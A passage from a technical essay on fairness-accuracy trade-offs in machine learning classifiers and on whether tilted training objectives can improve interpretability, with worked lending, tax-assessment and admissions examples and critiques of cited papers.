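|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 53% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 30% | 11% |
| Error | 24% | 27% |

This rule treats people with the same record the same way, but it misses demographic parity by 30 points and equal opportunity by 27. It turns away a larger share of good borrowers in group 2 because more of them have a weak record (21 of 45, against 12 of 60 in group 1).

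Better information would remove the conflict between lower error and equalized odds, but not the conflict between lower error and demographic parity. If the records determined the outcome exactly, the best classifier would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else. Equalized odds would then hold, with true positive rates of 100% and false positive rates of 0% in both groups. But each group's approval rate would equal its base rate, and the base rates would still differ by 15 points. A classifier with zero error can satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

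### Calibration as a by-product of ordinary training

The lender's untilted scores do satisfy one fairness criterion. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repaying in both groups, so the scores are calibrated by group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, prove that training on the average loss generally leads in this direction. For the squared loss, their bound is

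calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss).

The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the actual outcome rate among members of their group with the same score. The excess loss is the model's average loss minus that of an ideal score, which uses both the inputs and the group. With an excess loss of 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04, but with an excess loss of 0.01 the bound rises to 0.4, so it is informative only for models already close to ideal.

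Liu and colleagues also prove that a model close to the ideal must violate the score versions of equalized odds and demographic parity when base rates differ. As the excess loss shrinks, the minimum violation of equalized odds approaches the unpredictability of the outcome multiplied by the variation in base rates. The minimum violation of demographic parity approaches the variation in base rates alone. In the lender's case, people who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 2. The theorem only sets a minimum, so a particular improvement in the model could still narrow a gap.

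In one experiment, logistic regression was used to predict which of 48,842 people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. When the scores were divided into tenths, the confidence intervals for men's and women's actual outcome rates overlapped in every tenth, even when sex was not an input. With more training data, a given score came closer to implying the same outcome rate for men and women, but the violation of equalized odds did not shrink.

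These guarantees depend on a flexible enough model, enough data, and inputs from which the group can be roughly inferred. The earlier example in which everyone has the same input doesn't meet the last condition. ERM gives everyone in that example a score of 0.76, which is far from the true rate in either group, so calibration fails while the parity metrics hold. If the input reveals the group, calibration holds and the parity metrics fail.

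A developer usually can't make a model both calibrated and equal in its error rates across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error requirement, such as equal false negative rates. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores was about this conflict. ProPublica journalists objected that Black and white defendants had different false positive rates, and the company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were calibrated by race.

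Calibration is also a weak standard. A lender could score every applicant at their group's base rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling applicants apart within a group.

A tilted objective miscalibrates an unrestricted model's scores. If the input reveals the group, however, the tilt distorts the scores in the same way in every group, and the developer can still correct them by rescaling.

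### The lowest possible cost of parity

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derive how much accuracy the best possible classifier must lose to reach each level of fairness on a parity metric. The resulting curve is the fairness frontier. No accuracy is lost up to the level of fairness that the error minimiser already achieves. Beyond that, each changed decision adds expected error that depends on the distance between the person's probability of a positive label and the threshold. With a threshold of one half, changing the decision for someone with probability p adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes.

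The lender can achieve demographic parity by approving 30 more people in group 2, chosen at random from those with weak records. Each extra approval adds 0.4 expected mistakes, so the total rises from 51 to 63 among the 200 applicants, and the error from 25.5% to 31.5%. Refusing 30 people with strong records in group 1 would add 18 expected mistakes instead of 12.

Refusing 20 people in group 1 with strong records achieves equal opportunity with the fewest added mistakes. It adds 12 mistakes and lowers group 1's true positive rate to 53%, the same as group 2's. Raising group 2's rate to 80% would take 40 more approvals and add 16 mistakes. The change that achieves demographic parity with the fewest added mistakes also adds 12, but it gives more loans to group 2, while the equal opportunity change only takes loans away from group 1.

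Demographic parity would add much less error if the people whose decisions have to change were close to the threshold. If people with strong records had a 55% chance of repaying and people with weak records had a 45% chance, it would add only three mistakes, or 1.5 percentage points of error. Menon and Williamson also show that the added error is smaller when group membership is hard to predict from the inputs.

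When a model can't use group membership directly, the best rule sets a threshold for each person that depends on the probability, given the inputs, that the person belongs to the group with more positive decisions. The developer can train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combine them. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these threshold corrections to several sensitive features at once.

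### A lower bound on the cost of equal error

Some people define fairness as equal error, or more generally equal cost, in every group. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a lower bound on the overall cost of a model in terms of the ratio between group costs. Let b be a group with share p of the population, and let ε be the average cost outside the group divided by the average cost inside it. Then

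overall cost ≥ ε × (lowest possible cost in b), if ε is at most 1.

If ε is above 1, the right-hand side has an extra factor of 1 − p.

The proof uses the fact that the overall loss is a weighted average of the losses inside and outside the group. If the loss outside is ε times the loss inside, and ε is at most 1, the average must be at least ε times the loss inside. The loss inside can't be below its own minimum, so the overall loss is at least ε times that minimum.

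In the two-group example with an input that reveals the group, the lowest possible errors are 10% for group A and 20% for group B. Equal error means ε = 1, so the overall error must be at least 20%, up from 12% under ERM. Raising group A's error to 20% achieves this minimum.

| Group A's error divided by group B's | Than's lower bound | Lowest achievable overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ERM) | 10% | 12% |
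| 0.75 | 15% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

The bound is therefore exact at equality and slightly too low elsewhere. A conflict arises only when one group is harder to predict than the other. If the lowest possible error were 20% in both groups, ERM would already give equal error without raising overall error. Than's summary of the theorem, that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", goes too far.

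The theorem also defines a group as a region of the inputs, so it doesn't apply when the group can't be determined from the input. In that version of the example, ERM has an error of 80% in group B. Substituting this into the formula would imply that equal error requires an overall error of at least 80%, but guessing by coin flip gives both groups an error of 50%.

The theorem also does not limit parity metrics, although Than suggests that a suitable choice of cost would cover them. For demographic parity, the suggested cost is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. The theorem requires the lowest possible cost to be above zero, but a model that approves nobody has zero cost. The false negative rate has the same problem, because approving everybody makes it zero.

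Than has a separate result for limited data, which applies even if a perfect classifier exists. The proof divides the inputs outside group b into at least twice as many cells as there are training examples, and gives each cell a random label. At least half of the cells then contain no training examples, so a learner can only guess their labels, and the expected error outside the group is at least 25%. Than concludes that the expected cost ratio is at least 1/4 for some such problem, and presents this as proof that finite data make disparity unavoidable. But the bound doesn't rule out equal costs, which have a ratio of 1.

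The paper also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. Its construction doesn't establish this, because it applies to every learner, including one that ignores fairness. For any number of training examples, some problem of this kind gives that learner a high error.

A third theorem covers limited models. It replaces the lowest possible cost in group b with the lowest cost that any available model can reach there. The inequality still holds when the group can't be determined from the input, but it can be very loose. In the one-input example, it gives a minimum of 20% for equal error, while the real minimum is 50%. The theorem is still a useful reminder that some conflicts come from the model, and that a more flexible model, or one with better inputs, may lower the error in the worse-served group without raising it elsewhere.

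### Models that can gain on both counts

The frontier describes the best possible classifiers, and most real models fall short of it. For the lender with strong and weak records, the lowest possible error with an approval gap of 15 points is 28.5%. A lender whose current model has an error of 33% and a gap of 30 points could therefore reduce both. For a lender that already uses the error minimiser, the same reduction in the gap would raise its error by three percentage points.

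Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found such joint gains in accuracy and fairness in US property taxes. Assessors often have little information about each home, so their valuations tend to fall too close to the local average. Suppose a county taxes homes at 1% and values both a $150,000 home and a $600,000 home at $300,000. Each owner pays $3,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value but 0.5% of the more expensive one's. This pattern is called regressivity, and the researchers call an assessment system fairer when it has less of it.

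One study used data on 26 million property sales in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties from 2018 to 2023. About 98% of counties had regressive assessments. In one experiment, the researchers trained two models to predict sale prices in each of 2,059 counties. The first model used three characteristics of the property, and the second added between one and 12 more. With the added characteristics, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

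A second experiment added neighbourhood census data to the assessors' existing valuations in 1,619 counties. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved in both error and fairness, and nine showed a trade-off between the two.

These experiments are strong evidence that better information can improve both accuracy and fairness. But in most counties the changes were not statistically significant, and the experiments added inputs rather than changing the training objective. The fairness measure also compares assessments with sale prices, so a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly fair by this measure, though not necessarily by demographic parity.

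Even in this setting, greater accuracy doesn't always improve fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals usually lower the assessed value, so they can make the system more accurate by correcting overvalued expensive homes, but also more regressive because overvalued cheap homes are corrected less often.

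Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, adjusted models after training to reduce disparities between groups in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety projects. Healthcare IT News quotes their conclusion that fairness improved substantially without sacrificing accuracy. The result held across policy areas, levels of available resources, time and relative group sizes. In slides for a later talk, Ghani (2022) presented a choice between a design that was 72.7% efficient and designs for equality or equity, each at an additional cost of 2%, so the trade-off may be small rather than zero.

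Menon and Williamson's analysis offers a plausible reason. If a programme has a fixed number of places, fairness may require swapping only people near the cutoff. For instance, a programme with 100 places might replace 20 people who each have a 52% chance of needing help with 20 who each have a 48% chance. On average, it would reach only 0.8 fewer people in need. However, these results don't support relying on a tilted objective, because the improvement came from adjustments aimed directly at the disparity.

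Large neural networks can also become both fairer and more accurate if their accuracy on a minority group can be improved. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) trains a detector to recognise inputs that probably come from a minority group, and applies a small correction to the network's weights only for those inputs. For example, if the minority is 10% of people, the detector finds 80% of them, and the correction raises accuracy for those it finds by 20 points, overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. If the detector also flags 5% of the majority by mistake, and the correction lowers accuracy for them by 10 points, that takes away 0.45 points and leaves a net gain of 1.15. The researchers report higher worst-group accuracy without a loss in overall performance on image and language benchmarks.

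The results are less encouraging in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, where the gap penalty usually reduced overall accuracy. The difference may be partly due to the starting point, because a well-tuned network has less room to improve in both accuracy and fairness.

In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating the best achievable tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. It needs only each person's group and probability of the positive outcome. For a given fairness weight, it calculates the best threshold for each group and the resulting error and fairness gap, then repeats this with other weights to trace the frontier. They tested it on synthetic data, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, where the probabilities come from averaging several people's labels for the same image.

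Three existing fairness methods had higher error than the estimated frontier at the same level of fairness. A fourth, MIFPO, often appeared to beat the frontier on demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to MIFPO optimising a different lower bound. Many of the methods also had more error than necessary when fairness imposed no constraint, so some of the extra error that seems to come from fairness may come from inefficiency in the methods. On Adult, though, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the estimated frontier can't reflect information that the regression missed.

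### When the measured error is misleading

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in each group would repay and that the inputs identify them perfectly, but the records wrongly list 36 of the 60 in group 2 as defaulters. Only 40% of those 60 then have the label "repaid", so the classifier with the lowest measured error refuses all 60.

| Decision for good applicants in group 2 | Measured error, group 2 | True error, group 2 | Measured true positive rate, group 2 |
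|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 24% | 60% | 0% |
| Approve | 36% | 0% | 100% |

Group 1 has accurate labels and a true positive rate of 100%, so an equal opportunity constraint would make the lender approve the good applicants in group 2 as well. The measured error would rise, but the true error would fall to zero. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a general result of this kind from Blum and Stangl (2020). For certain kinds of biased labels, ERM with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the classifier with the lowest true error.

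Tilting wouldn't help here, because in an unrestricted model a tilt on individual losses leads to the same refusals as ERM. Group DRO on the measured error would also lead to refusals, because approving raises the worst-group error from 24% to 36%. Collapse does harm in this case even though fairness and true accuracy don't conflict.

The constraint is right only if the labels are wrong in the way the developer supposes. If the records for group 2 were accurate, the constraint would make the lender approve 36 people who would default. The data look identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as an audit of how the lender recorded defaults.

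Wrong group proportions in the training data can also mislead. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a minority that makes up 10% of a medical model's training data but 30% of the patients it will serve. A fairness penalty might raise accuracy for the minority only because it gives them more influence in training. To measure how much the fairness penalty itself raises error, they recommend first reweighting the ERM baseline towards the correct proportions. With limited data, the best weight for the minority is between 10% and 30%, because heavy weights on a few examples make the model less stable.

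### Estimating a trade-off from limited data

Even with correct labels and proportions, a trade-off curve estimated from a sample differs from the true one. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney analyse this difference in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised 2026) for a linear model shared by two groups. They measure fairness by the difference between the groups' average squared errors. The developer picks a point on the curve by choosing how much weight to give each group's error, then estimates the corresponding model from data.

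Their main finding is that limited data can affect groups very unevenly. Suppose the best prediction is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the developer weights the groups equally. The best shared prediction is 0.5, which gives each group an excess squared error of 0.25. If a small sample leads the developer to estimate the second group's best prediction as 1.2, the shared prediction becomes 0.6, and the excess errors become 0.36 and 0.16. Their average has risen by only 0.01, but the groups now differ by 0.20. The estimation error has in effect given the second group more weight.

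Fallah and colleagues find two sources of this problem: noise in the outcomes, and uncertainty about how the inputs are distributed in each group. This uncertainty matters more when the groups need very different models. In that case, a developer who doesn't know the input distributions should collect similar numbers of examples from both groups, even if one group has more weight in the objective. If the developer does know them, the best allocation takes more examples from groups that have more weight, noisier outcomes or inputs that matter more to the objective.

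They prove that the gap between the estimated and true frontier shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data. Their sharpest results are for linear regression, but they find similar uneven distortion in logistic regression. A small study could therefore show a trade-off that doesn't exist in the population or miss a real one.

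### Metric by metric

The table assumes an unrestricted model, a decision threshold of one half and, except in the last row, correct labels. Collapse counts as a problem if a developer was relying on tilting individual losses to improve the metric.

| Metric | Does the error minimiser satisfy it? | Is collapse a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | Yes, always | No |
| Lowest possible worst-group error | Yes, if the input reveals the group or if the more likely outcome at each input is the same in every group; otherwise not necessarily | Only if neither condition holds, and a tilt on group losses may then help |
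| Equal error in every group | Only in special cases, such as groups that are equally hard to predict when the input reveals the group | Yes, if the errors differ, though equalising them may only harm the better-served group |
| Demographic parity | Only if the classifier predicts the positive outcome for the same share of each group | Yes, if the shares differ, and even perfect prediction won't help if base rates differ |
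| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Yes, if the inputs fully determine the outcome or the groups have the same distribution of true probabilities; otherwise usually not | Usually, though better inputs can reduce the conflict |
| Calibration by group | The scores from ordinary training do, if there is enough data and the input reveals the group | No, but the tilt distorts the scores until the developer rescales them |
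| True error when labels are biased | Not necessarily, since the classifier minimises measured error | Yes, if the bias is strong enough to change decisions |

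## Whether a tilt can serve interpretability

Error, worst-group error and the parity metrics depend only on a model's decisions, whereas interpretability depends on the model's form or on how well people understand it.

### One classifier in two forms

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) points out that the same classifier can be written in both a readable and an unreadable form. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job and no debts, or owns a home and has savings, or has a guarantor and a clean record. The same policy can also be written as a list of eight requirements, each of which the applicant can meet in three ways, such as "has a steady job, or owns a home, or has a guarantor". If each of the three routes to approval had five conditions instead of two, the list would have 125 requirements.

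Both forms approve the same people. If they also give the same scores, every applicant's loss is the same under both, and so are the mean, the tilted value, the CVaR and the maximum. A criterion that uses only the losses therefore gives the readable form no advantage.

This is true at any tilt and for models of any capacity. Even without the collapse that Holland warned about, a tilt wouldn't optimize for interpretability. It could still affect a model's form indirectly by changing the weights that training produces. Holland's experiment recorded only the overall size of the weights, which is a weak proxy for simplicity because a network with small weights can still have millions of them.

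### Measures of interpretability

The usual numerical measure of interpretability is sparsity, which may mean the number of features with nonzero coefficients, leaves in a decision tree or rules in a list. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers sparsity useful for structured data, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but not for every domain.

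But ten leaves and ten coefficients aren't equally easy to understand. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing different kinds of model by decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction. They also judged each model's simulatability, or how well a person could work through its reasoning. The table shows their results for the COMPAS data on reoffending.

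| Model | Decision complexity | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | Medium to high |
| Tree of depth 2 | 7 | High |
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | High |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 700 | Low |
| Tree grown by a standard method | 779 | Medium |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | Low |

The two measures don't always agree. The neural network has lower decision complexity than the large tree, but a person can follow a single path through the tree, while every connection in the network may affect the result.

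When a simpler model is used to explain a black box, fidelity measures how often the two agree. Rudin objects that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong one time in ten, and that even one that closely matches the black box's predictions may use different features. For example, an explanation might predict rearrest from race when the black box uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

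The most direct measure is a test of people, such as asking them to predict what the model will do in new cases.

A developer can put sparsity into the training objective, either as a penalty,

error + C × number of features used,

or as a limit on that number. Gradient descent can't minimise a count, for the same reason that it can't minimise the zero-one loss. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, instead use mixed-integer programming, in which a solver searches over whole-number choices and can prove that it has found the best one. Fidelity can also serve as a constraint. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest allowing only those models that some simple model approximates well. Tests of people are too slow to run at every training step, but a developer can use them to choose between finished models.

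### Whether simple models cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it let them find and correct errors in the data. Rudin also reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of those factors wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

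*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation for such results based on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best. A large set is more likely to include a model that is also simple or fair. The set is probably large if very different algorithms perform about equally well. A developer can check this before starting the harder search for a simple model.

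They also measured the share of models in a class that belong to the set. As they moved to deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, the training loss at first fell while this share stayed about the same or grew. Later the loss levelled off and the share fell. They saw this pattern in all 52 datasets. It suggests that extra complexity eventually stops reducing training loss, but it doesn't show that this happens while the model is still small enough to read.

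According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Researchers can now check for this directly in small decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gave the first method for listing every near-optimal sparse tree on real datasets, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a newer method that approximates the full set.

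Dziugaite and colleagues show why both sides of the dispute can point to real examples. Restricting training to interpretable models can't lower the minimum achievable error, but it can bring the trained model's error closer to that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10% for a large model and 12% for a small tree. With a few hundred training examples, the large model might reach only 16% while the tree reaches 13%. With a million examples, both would be close to their minimums, and the large model would have the lower error.

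Requiring a simple model can also make training harder. Learning a formula with three rules, like the lender's, takes more than polynomial time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Learning the longer equivalent formula takes only polynomial time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise sparsity take significantly longer to train.

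Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find a small cost in accuracy:

- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.
- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network with readable internal features. It matched black-box models on two datasets and beat other interpretable models on nearly all of them. On another dataset, it did worse than one of the leading neural networks.
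- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an older study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which the best interpretable method was on average less than 5% below random forests in accuracy.

These results don't carry over to images or text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. Even for tabular data, *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious.

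### When simplicity costs equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple rules can be worse on both accuracy and fairness. They measure fairness by the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group. The simple rules they study ignore some features and give everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. They assume that group membership doesn't affect a person's true qualifications, but that fewer people in the disadvantaged group have highly qualified profiles. Under these assumptions, they prove that for every simple rule that averages together people with different qualifications, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer.

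One of their examples is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose it has 50 places for 200 applicants with the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Applicants with strong essays have a true qualification of 80, and the others have 40. Strong essays came from 60 of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged ones.

| Admission rule | Average qualification of those admitted | Places for the disadvantaged group |
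|---|---|---|
| Grades, then a lottery | 58 | 25 |
| Grades and group | 64 | 0 |
| Grades and essays, then a lottery | 80 | 17 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then a lottery | 70 | 38 |

The last rule follows the construction in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof, and it beats the grades-only rule in both columns. But it uses group membership, which the law may forbid, and it gives no priority to the 60 advantaged applicants whose essays are just as strong. Reading everyone's essays would cut the disadvantaged group's places from 25 to 17. The theorem therefore shows that some more complex rule is better than the simple one, but not that more complex models are generally fairer.

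The table also illustrates their other main result. Once the college stops reading essays, group membership becomes a clue to essay quality. A college that wants the most qualified students then has a reason to consider group membership, and doing so hurts everyone in the disadvantaged group.

### Fair models that people can read

Jo and colleagues trained decision trees one to three levels deep, using a solver to maximise accuracy while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. They compared these trees with more complex models trained by other fairness methods on COMPAS, Adult and a German credit dataset. At the same level of disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate. However, the trees often achieved almost complete parity, which the other methods rarely did.

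Simplicity may account for less than the full 4.2 points. The solver didn't finish optimising the three-level trees within its three-hour limit, and on Adult the researchers trained the trees on only 2,700 people because of the computation required.

Langlade and colleagues measured how much fairness can vary among models that are almost equally accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree on up to 20%, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The researchers used a solver to find the models with the most extreme gaps in each direction.

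The task in the table is to predict who will default on a credit card payment. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women than for men. A tolerance of 1% lets the error rise by 1% of the difference between the best model's error and the error of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Type of model | Tolerance | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Points system, up to 15 coefficients | 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 points |
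| Points system, up to 9 coefficients | 1% | No such model |
| Points system, up to 9 coefficients | 5% | −9.8 to −1.7 points |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 questions | 1% | −27.9 to +19.3 points |
| Decision diagram, up to 4 questions | 1% | −27.2 to +18.1 points |

With at most nine coefficients and a tolerance of 5%, even the points system most favourable to women predicts default slightly more often for women than for men, a gap of −1.7 points. That gap is an average over five samples of 500 people and has a standard deviation of 11 points, so Langlade and colleagues go too far in concluding that discrimination is certifiably inevitable on this dataset under these limits.

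Decision diagrams, which resemble trees with branches that can rejoin, leave much more room for fairness. But each question in a diagram can use a weighted sum of many features, so four such questions may be harder to follow than nine coefficients.

On COMPAS, points systems needed at least 14 coefficients to stay within a tolerance of 1%. With a tolerance of 20%, five coefficients were enough. But on average, these models predicted reoffending for African-Americans at a rate at least 18.7 percentage points higher than for everyone else. A developer who insists on a very short rule may therefore have to accept a large gap between groups.

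### Tilting a small tree

Holland's theorem assumes an unrestricted model. A small tree is restricted because it gives everyone who reaches the same leaf the same score, so a tilt can change the tree's decisions. This follows from the theorem's assumptions and the arithmetic below, not from an experiment.

Suppose a lender may ask only one yes-or-no question about each of 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. Question A splits them into two groups of 50, one with 43 who would repay and the other with 7. Question B picks out 30 who would all default and leaves 70, of whom 50 would repay.

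| Quantity | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 14% | 20% |
| Mean log loss (ERM) | 0.405 | 0.419 |
| Tilted log loss, t = 1 | 0.527 | 0.490 |
| Good applicants refused | 7 | 0 |
| Defaulters approved | 7 | 20 |

ERM chooses question A, and a tilt of 1 chooses question B. The tilted tree approves everyone who would repay, so it satisfies equal opportunity for any choice of groups. This is luck, because if we swap the labels "repay" and "default", the same tilt leads the lender to refuse 20 good applicants instead of 7.

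The tilt works here by changing which question the tree splits on. Once the questions are fixed, each leaf behaves like a single input to an unrestricted model, so the more common outcome in the leaf determines the decision at any tilt. If the solver minimises the zero-one loss directly, as in Jo and colleagues' method, a tilt on individuals doesn't help, because the tree with the lowest error is still optimal. A tilt on groups could still change the tree.

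Both trees in the example have one question and two leaves, so the tilt changed who gets a loan without making the rule any easier to understand.

### Tests of tilted training

At least one study has tested tilted training against an interpretability metric, though not in a classifier. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally corresponding to a concept. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features. Ordinary training favours common concepts, so they applied a large tilt to this loss to capture rare ones.

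They then used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain each feature based on ten texts that strongly activated it. Using only this explanation, the model predicted which of ten new texts would activate the feature. On physics papers, its predictions were better for autoencoders trained with a tilt than for those trained with ERM on the same specialised data. The ERM autoencoders did no better than a baseline trained on general web text.

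The researchers suggest that the tilt may have helped by producing broader features. But a broad description, such as "punctuation in scientific writing", can be easy to apply without explaining much about the model. The tilted autoencoder also had fewer active features. If the features that are hardest to describe drop out, the average score rises without any feature becoming clearer. The loss already included a sparsity penalty, so the result doesn't show that a tilt alone favours simplicity. The same paper reports a 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy, but the autoencoders behind that gain were trained with ERM.

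The question appears to be open for classifiers. Jo and colleagues and Langlade and colleagues used parity metrics rather than a tilt or another worst-case objective. Researchers could first test this without a new training method by listing all the near-optimal small trees for a dataset and calculating each tree's error, number of leaves and tilted log loss. If trees with a low tilted loss have no fewer leaves than other trees with the same error, choosing by tilted loss won't make the model smaller.

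The main experiment would train trees at several tilts, applied to individuals and to groups, with the same limit on the number of leaves. Volunteers who didn't know the training objective would study a tree and then predict its decisions in new cases. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% correct would take about 290 predictions per objective, and more because one person's answers aren't independent. The experiment should also include ERM trees with a direct penalty on the number of leaves. If those trees are as easy to predict at the same error and worst-group error, a developer who wants an interpretable model has no reason to add a tilt.
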